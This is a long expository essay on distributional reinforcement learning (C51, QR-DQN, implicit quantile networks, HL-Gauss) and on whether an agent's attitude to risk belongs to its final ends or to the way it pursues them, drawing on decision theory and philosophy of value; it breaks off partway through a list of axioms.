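# Distributional Value Learning and Whether Attitudes to Risk Are Part of What an Agent Ultimately Wants

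## Reward, value and the question of where an agent's ends lie

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents that learn from the consequences of their actions. The agent, such as a program playing a video game or a robot looking for its charging station, receives a number called the reward after each action and gradually learns to favour the actions that bring the most reward in the long run. Neuroscientists use the same mathematics to model how people and other animals learn. Most such agents estimate only the average result of an action, but in distributional reinforcement learning the agent estimates the probability of each possible result. Engineers can make such an agent cautious or daring. A cautious agent may prefer the safer of two actions even when the riskier one brings more reward on average.

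Philosophers disagree about whether people who turn down favourable bets ultimately want to avoid risk, just as they want money or comfort, or whether their caution is part of how they pursue what they want. Answering this question for a learning agent also requires knowing which part of the agent holds its wants, and that is disputed too.

### How a reinforcement learner works

At each step the agent is in some state, chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, illustrates this with a program that learnt to play Atari games. The state is the pattern of pixels on the screen, the actions are the moves a human player could make with the joystick and button, and the reward comes from the game score.

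The return is the sum of all rewards from now on. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor, γ (gamma), between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, three successive rewards of 10 make a return of 10 + 9 + 8.1 = 27.1. The value of a state or an action is the expected return from it, which is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. An action that brings no immediate reward can still have a high value. For example, a move in an Atari game may leave the score unchanged but be the only way to reach the part of the game where the high scores are.

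Nobody gives the agent these values. It learns them from its prediction errors:

prediction error = reward + γ × (value of what comes next) − (value predicted before)

After each step, the agent adjusts its estimate by a fraction of the error, and this fraction is called the learning rate. In *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026), de Font-Reaulx gives the example of a mouse that hears a sound and then gets cheese, a reward of 1. If the sound starts with a value of 0 and nothing of value follows the cheese, the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value of the sound rises from 0 to 0.1. Next time, the error is 0.9 and the value rises to 0.19, and with enough repetitions it approaches 1. If a light regularly precedes the sound, the light gains value too, because it leads to something that now has value. In this way, credit for a reward passes back along the chain of events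 that led to it.

If the cheese comes only half the time, some errors are positive and others negative. They balance when the estimate reaches 0.5, and it then hovers around that value. This is the correct average, but it doesn't show that the mouse never gets half a reward.

### A sure 5, or an even chance of 11

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, describe a choice between two actions. One reliably brings a return of 5. The other brings 11 with probability 0.5 and otherwise 0, an average of 5.5. An agent that maximises the average return always gambles, but Skalse and Abate point out that people might well prefer the reliable 5.

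An agent is risk averse about some good if it prefers a sure amount of it to a gamble with the same average amount. An agent that takes the 5 does slightly more than this definition requires, because it gives up half a unit on average to avoid the spread.

An agent that has met both options many times might take the 5 for several reasons. Each extra unit of return may matter less to it than the last, so that it values 11 more than 5 but less than twice as much. It may care about the chances themselves and want, as an end in itself, to avoid an even risk of ending with nothing. It may want only return, and value every unit equally, but pursue it cautiously by giving the worse possibilities more weight than their probability. Or its caution may come from how it estimates value. For instance, bad surprises may move its estimates more than good ones do, so that its estimate for the gamble has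 settled below 5.

These answers disagree about the agent's ends. A final end is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental end is something it wants for what it leads to, as most people want money. Safety is one of the agent's final ends if the agent has a desire about chances, but it is neither kind of end if the agent is only cautious in how it pursues return.

### Why reward is the usual candidate

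*Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* (Aronowitz, 2024) observes that reward and value correspond loosely to final and instrumental ends. Ordering an ice cream has a high value because it leads towards a reward, but the reward comes only with eating it. Explanations of an agent's choices also stop at reward. A chess program gives up a bishop because the resulting position has a higher value, and the position has a higher value because it tends to lead to a win, which brings reward, and the program has no further end that the reward serves.

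The reward hypothesis, that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal, generalises this. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a position paper, counts the hypothesis among the field's implicit assumptions. Because it refers to the expected sum, the hypothesis combines two claims, that agents pursue reward and that they rank gambles over it by the average. An agent that takes the 5 could therefore pursue only reward and still not fit the hypothesis.

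Butlin argues that a reinforcement learner literally has goals, and with them a standard by which its behaviour succeeds or fails, because it keeps an action in its repertoire on the basis of what the action led to later. On this view, its learning history gives it goals in much the way that natural selection gives the heart its function. An image classifier that learns from labelled pictures, by contrast, is corrected after each picture, and its answers don't affect which picture comes next.

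### The standard and what learning adjusts to meet it

Sripada's May 2026 talk, *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, draws the sharpest line between an agent's ends and the rest of its makeup. On his account, every machine learning algorithm has one part that sets the criterion of success and another that learning adjusts to meet it. In reinforcement learning, the criterion is the reward function, which fixes how much reward each event brings. Learning adjusts the agent's values and habits of action. The reward function therefore determines which things the agent seeks for their own sake.

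An agent whose reward function ranks cheese above grapes may still end up with grapes by accident, or because it does not know which action leads where. But if its value estimates are accurate and it makes no mistakes, it chooses the cheese. Experience cannot teach it to prefer grapes, because it learns by using the reward function to tell better from worse. A higher-order reward function would let the agent choose among lower ones, but the higher-order function would itself be fixed.

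One apparent counterexample is a Bayesian reasoner, who revises probabilities as evidence comes in and can converge on the truth from poor initial probabilities. Perhaps an agent can likewise converge on good ends from poor ones. Sripada replies that this comparison pairs the wrong parts. The Bayesian's probabilities correspond to the agent's values, because learning adjusts both. The reward function corresponds to the standard of accuracy, which the Bayesian never revises. Sripada does allow that people form new attachments. Someone with an inborn liking for companionship and athletic display may come to love the Detroit Lions, an American football team, which then becomes a source of reward. But the basis on which such attachments form stays fixed.

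We can use this distinction to test whether an agent that takes the 5 learned its caution as a way to meet some standard, or whether the caution is part of the standard. The test is useful but doesn't settle whether caution is a final end, because Sripada equates the standard with the reward function, and strictly the standard includes more. An ordinary reinforcement learner succeeds to the extent that it achieves a high *expected discounted* return, so averaging and discounting are as much a part of its standard as the reward function is. Yet it would be odd to conclude that the agent wants averages for their own sake. Something can therefore be part of the standard without being a final end, and this might be true of caution even if it is wholly unlearned.

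### Reward as evidence

De Font-Reaulx doubts that people and animals aim at reward signals. In the standard theory, reward both updates the agent's estimates and is what the agent aims at. A signal suited to updating has to be simple and inborn, such as the response to rich food or to injury. If people also aimed at that signal, science and love would only be means to more of it, and the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that triggered it.

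A rival proposal identifies reward with progress towards goals that people acquire. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, start from the fact that the environment does not supply rewards. The taste of an apple is a sensation, and the animal has to work out what it is worth. They suggest that people form set points, which are desired levels of things like warmth, food, financial stability or moral worth, and that reward is a reduction in the distance to them. An agent five units short of its set point, with no use for more, would have good reason to take the sure 5. De Font-Reaulx objects that acquiring a goal is itself a kind of learning, which already needs a target, so the proposal leads to a regress.

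On his own view, evidentialism, reward signals are evidence about a hidden quantity he calls basic value, which is the target. He compares this with sight, where signals from the retina are evidence about how far away an object is. Someone who wants a doughnut, reads that it contains 600 calories and then wants it less has revised an estimate of its value by inference, without a new reward. In the formal version, a hidden parameter fixes the basic value of every event, and the agent learns about the parameter from observations. Under standard assumptions, ordinary prediction-error learning still arrives at the right values if the signal is correct on average. It fails where the signal is systematically wrong, as sweetness would be for someone whose basic value was healthy eating. The textbook agent is the special case in which the reward signal and basic value are the same.

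De Font-Reaulx concludes that nothing has final or instrumental value without qualification, because every motive tracks expected basic value. That would cast doubt on the terms used to ask about caution. It also allows another reading of the example, in which 5, 11 and 0 are strengths of a signal. An agent might then take the 5 because it treats a signal of 11 as a sign of less than twice the basic value that a signal of 5 indicates. But if one restates the options in units of basic value, de Font-Reaulx's agent still maximises an average, and one can still ask why it should. He also leaves open whether anything in the world makes estimates of basic value accurate, so it is hard to say what a misleading signal is misleading about.

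### Ends in the way an agent divides the world

Aronowitz argues that rewards and learned values contain only part of what a person values. Before an agent can assign values, it has to divide the world into states and options, and she argues that this division is itself part of valuing. One of her examples is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now a convinced atheist, but still plans her lunch by asking whether to have meat or dairy. Another is Hamza, who always picks the option that is best for birds. When he buys windows, though, he sorts them into single and double panes and ignores the visible coatings that he knows are much safer for birds. If values lie only in rewards, Hamza cares fully about birds and reasons badly about windows, but Aronowitz calls him ambivalent.

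Aronowitz grants that for some artificial agents the division merely reflects the rewards. A designer who wants a robot to get through hedge mazes quickly can work out the best map for it from that goal, the range of mazes and the computation required, and the map then adds nothing to what the robot values. Human divisions have other sources. French speakers tend to use a new verb when a moving person changes direction, and German speakers do not. In an experiment that Aronowitz reports, French speakers watching films were more likely than German speakers to mark a new event at such a turn. This is good evidence that something besides present reward shapes how people divide up events. It is weaker evidence that dividing them is a form of valuing, since nobody would infer that French speakers care more about turns. Aronowitz knows of no experiment on cases like Masha's.

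Still, the way an agent divides up outcomes can be enough to make it cautious. An agent that sorts results only into "something" and "nothing" learns a single value for "something", so it prefers a certainty of something to an even chance of it. It therefore takes the 5, even though it has neither an unusual reward function nor a special rule for handling risk.

### Why a risk measure fits neither place

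Many cautious agents do have such a rule. A risk measure combines an action's possible returns and their probabilities into one number, which the agent maximises. One example is the average over the worst half of cases, which is 5 for the sure option and 0 for the gamble. The plain average is also a risk measure, but it ignores spread.

A risk measure is not a reward, because the agent does not receive it at any step. A designer can sometimes imitate its effect by changing the rewards. In a single choice, reducing the reward from 11 to 9 is enough, because it lowers the gamble's average to 4.5. Over several steps, however, the same change can reverse the agent's ranking of results that involve no risk. Without discounting, two rewards of 5 are worse than one reward of 11 but better than one of 9.

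Skalse and Abate prove that the problem is general. They consider rewards that depend only on the current state and action, with a discount factor of at least 0.5. If two such reward functions rank every conceivable course of events in the same order, then the returns under one are a positive multiple of the returns under the other, plus a constant. So no new reward function can keep the ranking while giving each additional unit of return less weight. Intuitively, whether a gamble is worth taking may depend on how much the agent has already earned, and a reward that depends only on the current step cannot reflect that. Environments shaped like a tree, whose paths branch and never rejoin, are an exception, but the designer must know the environment in detail, and the resulting rewards would not produce the same behaviour elsewhere.

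A risk measure is not a prediction either. Two agents can agree that the gamble brings 11 or 0 with even odds and still choose differently, one taking the gamble and the other the 5. More experience of the gamble would not show either to be mistaken.

This is why it is disputed whether risk measures belong to an agent's ends. Someone who counts caution among those ends can point out that the measure helps to define success, as the reward function does, and that ordinary value learning does not change it. Someone who sees caution as a way of pursuing ends can answer that the agent only ever obtains returns, never caution. Both can agree that the agent needs more than a stored average to apply most such measures. A gamble that pays 11 or 0 with equal probability has the same average, 5.5, as one that pays 6 or 5, but the average over the worst half of cases is 0 for the first and 5 for the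 second.

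## How agents learn the whole distribution of returns

A distributional agent estimates the return distribution, which gives the probability of each return that may follow an action. For the sure option, this is a return of 5 with probability 1. For the 11/0 gamble, it is a return of 11 or 0, each with probability 0.5. Because the agent estimates the whole distribution, it can tell apart even gambles that have the same average.

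Mathematicians studied return distributions as early as the 1970s, but reinforcement learning researchers long used them only for special purposes, such as building risk-sensitive agents. In *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017) argued that return distributions should be central to reinforcement learning, even for agents that aim only for a high average return.

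### The distributional Bellman equation

Ordinary value learning rests on Bellman's equation, by which the value of an action equals the expected reward plus γ times the expected value of what comes next. The distributional version leaves out the averaging:

Z(x, a) =ᴰ R(x, a) + γ Z(X′, A′)

Here Z(x, a) is the return from taking action a in state x, R is the reward, and X′ and A′ are the next state and the next action. All of these except x and a can vary by chance. The small D stands for equality in distribution, which means that both sides take each possible value with the same probability, though they may differ on any particular occasion. For example, two fair coins are equal in distribution even when one lands heads and the other tails.

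Suppose a move brings a reward of 1 and leads to the gamble, with γ at 0.9. Discounting reduces the 11 to 9.9 and leaves the 0 unchanged, and adding the reward raises both by 1. The return from the move is therefore 10.9 or 1, with even odds. The ordinary equation gives only the average of these, 5.95 (1 + 0.9 × 5.5), even though no return near 5.95 ever occurs.

If the agent's way of acting stays fixed, it can start from any guess and repeatedly replace the left side of the equation with the right. Bellemare and colleagues prove that the guess then converges on the true distribution. The proof doesn't cover an agent that changes its actions as it learns. In one of their examples, the agent can take a sure 0 or an even chance of 1 and −1. Both average 0, so an agent that maximises the average is indifferent between them, and some rules for breaking ties make it switch between them forever.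 Its predicted distribution then keeps switching too, although its estimate of the average is correct throughout. Maximising the average can therefore fail to determine how much risk an agent takes.

### C51: fixed returns, learned probabilities

A computer cannot store an arbitrary distribution, so every practical method approximates. The method of Bellemare and colleagues, C51, uses 51 evenly spaced return levels, which ran from −10 to 10 in their experiments. The levels never move. For each action, a neural network outputs the probability of each level, and after each step the agent updates these probabilities as follows:

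1. It finds the best action in the new state, which is the one whose distribution has the highest average.
2. It takes the distribution for that action, multiplies every level by γ and adds the reward it has just received.
3. The shifted levels now mostly fall between the fixed ones. The agent divides the probability of each between its two fixed neighbours, giving more to the nearer one. This is the projection.
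4. It adjusts the network so that its prediction for the original action moves closer to the result. The measure of closeness is cross-entropy, which is also standard for training image classifiers.

Suppose an agent has only four levels, at 0, 5, 10 and 15. The projection splits the probability of a payoff of 11 between the two nearest levels, with four-fifths going to 10 and one-fifth to 15. After many plays of the gamble, the agent gives 0 a probability of 0.5, 10 a probability of 0.4 and 15 a probability of 0.1. The average is still 5.5, but the agent now expects an occasional 15, which the gamble never pays.

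Lyle, Castro and Bellemare (2019), in *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the projection preserves the average if the levels cover every possible return. If the highest level were 10, the agent would count a payoff of 11 as 10, and its estimate of the gamble's average would fall to 5. It would then be indifferent between the gamble and the sure 5, even though neither its rewards nor its way of choosing penalizes risk.

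### QR-DQN: fixed fractions, learned returns

*Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) reversed the arrangement. Its agent, QR-DQN, keeps a set of equally probable return estimates for each action and learns their values. Each estimate approximates a quantile, which is the return below which a given fraction of cases falls. With two estimates, the fractions are 0.25 and 0.75, the midpoints of the lower and upper halves of the range from 0 to 1. The Atari experiments used 200 estimates per action.

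An estimate with fraction q falls by α × (1 − q) when a result is below it and rises by α × q otherwise, where α is the learning rate. The estimate stops drifting when the falls and rises balance, which happens when a fraction q of results lies below it.

The following table applies the rule to the 11/0 gamble. Both estimates start at 5.5, α is 1 to keep the arithmetic simple, and wins and losses alternate.

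| Play | Result | Estimate for 0.25 | Estimate for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 11 | 5.75 | 6.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 11 | 5.25 | 6.75 |
| 4 | 0 | 4.5 | 6.5 |

Each pair of one win and one loss lowers one estimate by 0.5 and raises the other by 0.5. After 22 plays the estimates are 0 and 11, which average 5.5. They then stay near those values, and stay closer if α is smaller.

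Each step depends only on the direction of the surprise, so a payoff of 1,100 on the first play would have moved both estimates as far as the 11 did. If the steps also grew with the size of the surprise, the estimates would settle on expectiles instead, which are averages that weight shortfalls and surpluses unequally.

An odd number of estimates causes a small problem. With three, the middle one has a fraction of 0.5, and for this gamble training can leave it anywhere between 0 and 11. If it ends up at 2, the three estimates average about 4.3, and an agent that maximises the average takes the sure 5. The choice looks like caution but comes from a crude approximation, as with the C51 agent whose levels stop at 10. The error shrinks as the number of estimates grows.

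When further steps follow, the agent takes each of its estimates for the next state, multiplies it by γ and adds the reward. It uses each of these sums as a result in the rule and compares every current estimate with every sum. This method needs no projection, and the designer doesn't have to guess the range of returns in advance.

Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, then removed the fixed list of fractions. Their network takes the state and a fraction as inputs and outputs the return at that fraction. For the gamble, a well-trained network outputs 0 for the fraction 0.25 and 11 for 0.75. In training, the agent draws fractions at random between 0 and 1 and applies a quantile update to each, so a single network learns all the quantiles. The size of the network and the amount of training limit its precision.

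### These agents still choose by the average

In their original form, C51 and QR-DQN use their distributions only to calculate an average. C51 multiplies each level by its probability and adds up the results, and QR-DQN averages its 200 estimates. The standard implicit quantile agent averages the network's outputs for 32 random fractions. Given a choice between the sure 5 and the gamble, all three would take the gamble once they had learned the odds accurately, as would an agent that had stored only the averages, 5 and 5.5. Learning a distribution therefore does not make an agent cautious. A designer can make the further change of having the agent choose by a risk measure instead of the average.

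Surprisingly, learning the distribution improved performance. Agents that do this are usually compared with DQN, which learns to play Atari games by estimating only averages. Researchers tested the agents on 57 games and expressed each score as a percentage of a human baseline. DQN had a median score of 79%, C51 178%, QR-DQN 211% and the implicit quantile agent 218%. The mean scores were 228%, 701%, 915% and 1,019%, but one game can change the mean substantially. Bellemare and colleagues first reported a mean of 1,010% for C51 and later corrected it, because they had let one game, *Atlantis*, run for longer than the standard 30 minutes. The median didn't change. Scores also vary between training runs. The comparison in the 2018 paper averages three runs of QR-DQN and gives it a median of 193%. Researchers still disagree about what produced these results.

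### Why the distribution helps

Lyle and colleagues narrowed down the possible explanations by giving the same experiences to two learners, one that learned averages and one that learned distributions. When both store a separate entry for every state and action, their averages agree after every update. Suppose both begin with an average of 5.5 for the gamble and a learning rate of 0.1, and then see a win. The ordinary learner moves to 5.5 + 0.1 × 5.5 = 6.05. The distributional learner raises the probability of 11 from 0.5 to 0.55, and 0.55 × 11 is also 6.05. Two such learners also choose the same actions, so the distribution cannot help by making the averages less noisy or by choosing better actions. The proof covers learners that store probabilities, as C51 does, but not the quantile rule, whose updates don't depend on the size of a surprise.

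The result also holds for many learners that estimate returns as a weighted sum of features of the state. When the two kinds of learner do differ there, learning the distribution can even hurt performance. The benefit therefore seems to depend on deep neural networks, which must learn which features of a state matter. Bellemare and colleagues had already suggested that distributions matter only when the agent has to approximate.

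One explanation is that predicting distributions improves those features. A network that predicts distributions must separate two states whose risks differ even if their average returns are the same, which a network that predicts only averages doesn't have to do. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) attributes the gains to the better representations that result. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives a related account, in which each probability or quantile serves as an auxiliary task, an extra prediction that helps train the network even though the agent doesn't strictly need it to maximise its average return.

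Dabney and colleagues tested the auxiliary-task idea on six games with implicit quantile networks. They reasoned that if an agent used only one random quantile fraction in each update, it would have no extra tasks, so its performance should drop towards that of DQN. The agent did learn more slowly early on, but by the end of training it still scored about three times as much as DQN. This counts against the simplest version of the idea, in which the agent must make many predictions at once. It is weaker evidence against the general idea, because the fraction changes between updates and the network still has to learn predictions for all the fractions eventually.

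The gains may instead come from how the network trains and have little to do with information about chance. A result in the original C51 paper suggests this. Bellemare and colleagues tested a version with only two return levels. With two levels, the average return determines both probabilities, so the agent learns nothing about chance beyond the average. This version still beat DQN in three of five games. Adding more levels improved performance further, but it also changed the training task.

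Recent work gives this explanation more weight. Chang, Osa and Harada (2026), in *Learning the Supports for Categorical Critic in Reinforcement Learning*, study HL-Gauss, a method that trains a network to output a histogram without modelling the return distribution. The agent calculates a single target number, as an ordinary learner does, and spreads it over the neighbouring levels in a bell shape. For the earlier move that brings a reward of 1 and leads to the gamble, a fully trained C51 agent's histogram has one peak near 1 and another near 10.9. An HL-Gauss agent averages the gamble before calculating the target, so its target is 5.95 and its histogram has a single peak around that number, a return that never occurs. Yet earlier studies that Chang and colleagues cite found that this kind of histogram training makes learning smoother and works better in large networks. At least part of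 C51's gains may therefore have come from its histogram format.

Chang and colleagues compare their agent with other HL-Gauss agents, so they don't measure how large that part is. They study the range of the histogram. A range that is too narrow cuts off extreme returns, and one that is too wide makes each level coarse. No fixed range suits all of training, because an agent's returns change greatly as it improves. Their agent learns the range during training. It matched the fixed-range version on most simulated control tasks and beat it on several, most clearly those with humanoid bodies. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, still takes the Atari results to show the importance of the distributional perspective. That may be right, but one would expect the same results if an agent benefited from the training method and not from knowing about risk.

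### Chance in the world and the agent's own ignorance

An agent can be sure of its estimates and still have a wide return distribution. After playing the 11/0 gamble ten thousand times, an agent has almost nothing left to learn about the odds, but its return distribution will stay wide however often it plays, because the outcome of each play is random. An agent can also be unsure when the true distribution is a single value. If a slot machine either always pays 11 or always pays 0, an agent doesn't know which until it has played once.

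Distributional agents estimate the randomness of returns. Dabney and colleagues distinguish this from what they call parametric uncertainty, the agent's uncertainty about its own estimates, and note that the return distribution isn't designed to capture the latter. After one lucky play of the gamble, a distributional learner may predict a return of 11 with near certainty, and its distribution doesn't show that this prediction rests on a single case.

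An agent can also be wrong about what kind of process it faces. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) describes a chemical process in which strong cooling lowers the temperature 90% of the time and fails to do so 10% of the time because of a disturbance. A controller can allow for these odds, but it can't tell from them alone whether the model that supplies them describes the plant accurately.

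The line between chance and ignorance depends on what an agent can observe. The Atari games in these experiments were deterministic, but C51 still learned spread-out distributions for them. In *Pong*, the exact moment of a reward depends on parts of the machine's memory that the agent cannot see, so its distribution has two peaks, one for a reward still to come and one for a reward already received. An observer who could see that memory would find nothing random about the timing. The distribution describes the variation that remains given the agent's inputs, and some of that variation comes from ignorance that more training cannot remove.

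Someone who refuses a gamble after a single try may just be allowing for how little they know. The agent that takes the sure 5 has encountered both options many times, so inexperience doesn't explain its caution.

### When a model is good enough only for averages

Some agents plan by learning a model of the world, which predicts the rewards and states that follow each action, and using it to compare courses of action before trying them. An agent that maximises average return can plan as well with an imperfect model as with a perfect one, provided the model gives the correct average return for every way of acting.

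A model that gets only the average returns right can be useless to an agent that cares about risk. *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand, 2023) gives an example with two actions. One always returns 0, and the other's return is equally likely to fall anywhere between −2 and 2. A model in which both actions always return 0 has the correct averages. But an agent that dislikes spread should avoid the second action, and it can't tell the two apart if it plans with this model.

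The error can also make an agent choose wrongly. Suppose an agent ranks options by their average return over the worst half of cases, and its model replaces the 11/0 gamble with a sure 5.5. By this measure the gamble actually scores 0 and the safe option scores 5, but the gamble scores 5.5 in the model, so the agent takes it. An observer would think the agent was bold, although its rule for choosing is cautious.

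Kastner and colleagues prove that a model that matches only average returns is reliable only for the average or for risk measures that rank options in the same order. The less weight a measure gives to the best cases, the more an agent using such a model can lose. A model that reproduces the whole return distribution for every way of acting would work for any risk measure, but learning one isn't feasible. So they match a few chosen statistics, such as the average return and the average squared return.

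They tested this in three small environments with agents that planned for the worst half of cases. The agents did better with models that matched the two statistics than with models that matched only averages. In a simulation of options trading, adding a statistics-matching model to an existing cautious agent improved its results whenever it focused on roughly the worst 80% of cases or fewer. With a model that matched only averages, the agent did poorly when it focused on the very worst cases. A designer who wants a cautious agent therefore has to change what it learns about the world as well as how it chooses.

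### Is a return distribution a belief?

A return distribution is plausibly a kind of belief, since experience corrects it and it is accurate to the extent that returns occur with the frequencies it gives them. Researchers sometimes describe it this way. Bellemare and colleagues write of the agent's "belief" when describing the two peaks in *Pong*. *Reinforcement Learning and its Connections with Neuroscience and Psychology* (2020) compares two states with the same average and says a distributional learner "would know" which is riskier. In Sripada's terms, the distribution is one of the things that learning adjusts, not part of the standard of success.

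On this reading, the distribution is not an attitude to risk, just as knowing the odds at roulette is not a taste for gambling. But a network trained with HL-Gauss can output a histogram of returns that doesn't give their probabilities, so whether a histogram is like a belief depends on what training makes it track.

A return distribution measures outcomes in the agent's own rewards, so it depends on those rewards as well as on the agent's beliefs about the world. Two agents may agree that there is a 30% chance of rain and still have different return distributions for a walk if only one of them minds getting wet.

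The distribution also depends on how the agent chooses, because it describes the returns from an action *given* what the agent will do afterwards. Suppose that a move leads, without reward or discounting, to the choice between the sure 5 and the gamble. The return from the move is 11 or 0 for an agent that will choose by the average, but 5 for certain for one that will choose by the worst half of cases. Each distribution is accurate for its agent, and they differ because each is partly a prediction of the agent's own later choices. If a designer changed the agent's rule for choosing, its old distribution would no longer be accurate.

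The belief-like reading does not specify which number an agent with an accurate distribution should act on. For the gamble, the average of 5.5 and the worst-half average of 0 are both correct summaries of the distribution.

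## The view that risk attitudes are the shape of a desire for outcomes

Economists and decision theorists usually explain caution by how much an agent desires each outcome. On this orthodox view, an agent takes the sure 5 because its desire for 11 is less than twice as strong as its desire for 5. It has no further attitude to the gamble, and safety is not one of its ends.

### Measuring desire by gambles

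The view rests on a method for measuring desire that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. *What is Risk Aversion?* (2016), which criticises the view, explains the method. Suppose an agent prefers outcome A to B and B to C, and we give A a utility of 1 and C a utility of 0. We then offer the agent a choice between B for certain and a lottery between A and C, and vary the chance of A until the agent is indifferent. If that happens when the chance of A is 3/4, the utility of B is 3/4.

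In the running example, the best outcome is 11 and the worst is 0. An agent that values every unit equally is indifferent between a sure 5 and a 45% chance of 11. A more cautious agent may need a 67% chance, which gives 5 a utility of 0.67. The method sets the utility of every lottery equal to the average utility of its prizes, so it can represent the agent's reluctance to gamble only through the utilities of the prizes. An agent is therefore risk averse about a good if and only if its utility for that good is concave, meaning that each extra unit adds less utility than the one before.

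The square root is a concave function. It gives the sure 5 a utility of 2.24, 11 a utility of 3.32, and 0 a utility of 0, so the gamble averages 1.66 and the agent takes the 5. This agent would swap the gamble for any sure amount above 2.75, whose square root is 1.66, and would choose the gamble over the sure 5 only if the prize were above 20. It is also the agent that needed a 67% chance of winning the 11, since 2.24 is about 67% of 3.32.

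### Is utility in the head or in the choices?

In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak describes two people who prefer a sure $50 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little else to buy. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but he would rather be sure of $50 than risk getting nothing. On the orthodox view, both have a concave utility function for money.

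Whether the orthodox view misdescribes Bob depends on what utility is. Realists hold that utility measures something the agent has independently of its preferences, such as the strength of its desires, so they should say that Bob's utility is linear and that the orthodox view is wrong about him. Constructivists hold that utility is just the quantity whose average the agent maximises, so they derive it from preferences. For them, this one choice does not distinguish Bob from Alice, and Bob's account of his own enjoyment need not count. Buchak thinks constructivism is now more common among philosophers.

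The realist version of the orthodox view makes the psychological claim that cautious agents desire each additional unit less than the last, which could be false. The constructivist version fails only if no utility function fits an agent's preferences, but it explains less. We can use it to show that an agent's choices fit a concave curve, but not to determine whether the agent reasons like Alice or like Bob.

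Even if expected utility fitted an agent's preferences perfectly, a different rule would fit them equally well. The statistician Leonard Savage proved that preferences satisfying certain axioms can be represented as maximising expected utility. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew points out in a blog post, *Buchak on risk and rationality II* (2014), that a rule that squares every probability and utility before multiplying them gives the same ranking if one starts from the square roots of Savage's probabilities and utilities. Pettigrew defends expected utility, but he concludes that its defenders need an argument for averaging that doesn't rely on such theorems.

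### A learning agent with a curved utility

To build an agent of this kind, a designer can leave the rewards alone and have the agent maximise the expected value of a concave function of its return. Skalse and Abate list three common choices: exponential functions, quadratic functions and a family of power functions that includes the square root. The exponential function is the main case in reinforcement learning:

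U(G) = −e^(−αG)

G is the return, and α (alpha) is a positive number that sets how cautious the agent is. All the utilities are negative, but only comparisons between them matter. With α at 0.1, the sure 5 has a utility of −0.61 and the gamble averages −0.67, so the agent takes the 5. If α is below about 0.033, it gambles.

An exponential agent's choice doesn't depend on how much it has already earned. Adding 20 to every outcome multiplies every utility by the same number, which leaves the ranking unchanged. This also helps the agent keep to its plans, at least without discounting. If the square-root agent already has 20, however, the safe option brings its total to 25, with a utility of 5. The gamble brings the total to 31 or 20, with an average utility of 5.02, so the agent now gambles.

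### Why no step-by-step reward can replace the curve

The curve cannot always be put into the rewards themselves, which would be simpler because an ordinary agent could then maximise the average. Suppose the square-root agent receives two rewards of 5 in a row, without discounting. The first raises its utility from 0 to 2.24, but the second raises it by only 0.93, to 3.16. Both steps may start in the same state and involve the same action, and a reward that depends only on those would have to be the same both times.

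The theorem by Skalse and Abate described earlier generalizes this point. If the discount factor is at least 0.5, a new step-by-step reward that ranks all courses of events in the same order can rescale or shift the return but not curve it. This rules out all three common functions.

The proof represents a course of events by how often each pairing of state and action occurs, with later occurrences counting for less. The return is a weighted sum of these counts. If γ is 0.5, successive steps count for 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, which add up to 2. Choosing which of two kinds each step belongs to can divide this total between them in any proportion, much as any number between 0 and 2 can be written in binary. Every intermediate mixture therefore corresponds to some course of events. If two reward functions rank all courses of events the same way, they must also rank the same mixtures as equally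 good, so their weighted sums can differ only in scale and starting point.

If γ is 0.4, the first step has a weight of 1 and all later steps together have a weight of only 0.67. Some divisions are then impossible and the proof fails, although Skalse and Abate don't know whether the theorem fails too. This gap matters little in practice, because discount factors are usually 0.9 or more. The condition that the theorem covers *all* courses of events matters more, because tree-shaped environments don't meet it.

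The theorem also concerns a full ranking of ways of acting. If a designer already knows which action a cautious agent should take in each state, they can give that action a reward of 0 and every other action −1. The agent will then learn the right behaviour, provided that this behaviour depends only on the current state. But the designer has to work out the right behaviour first, and the rewards may still misrank two imperfect ways of acting. This matters because an agent rarely finds the best way of acting in a complex environment.

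### Adding the reward so far to the state

The designer can get round the theorem by including the agent's running total in the state. A first 5, earned when the total is 0, and a second 5, earned when the total is 5, then start from different states, so the designer can give a reward of 2.24 for the first and 0.93 for the second. Each new reward is the increase in utility, so the rewards add up to the utility of the total, and an agent that maximises their expected sum takes the sure 5. If the original return is discounted, the state must also include the number of steps so far, and the agent must not discount the new rewards again.

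*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) applies the same construction to preferences about whole histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. It defines the reward for a step as the change in utility from adding that step to the history. In general, this requires a complete memory of the past, which a limited agent may not have. If utility depends only on the return, a running total is enough, but the agent then has to learn a separate value for each position at each total.

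In Sripada's terms, the construction moves caution into the reward function. Two agents behave alike, although one has plain rewards and applies a curve to their sum, while the other has curved rewards and applies no further curve. A defender of the orthodox view can treat these as two ways of writing one desire. If that is right, we cannot identify an agent's ends just by finding the quantity its programmers named "reward".

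### Where neutrality about return comes from

Bowling and colleagues set out to find exactly what must be true of an agent's goals for the reward hypothesis to hold. They treat goals as preferences between probability distributions over histories and give five axioms. The first four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's:

- **Completeness:** the agent prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them.
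- **Transitivity:** an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
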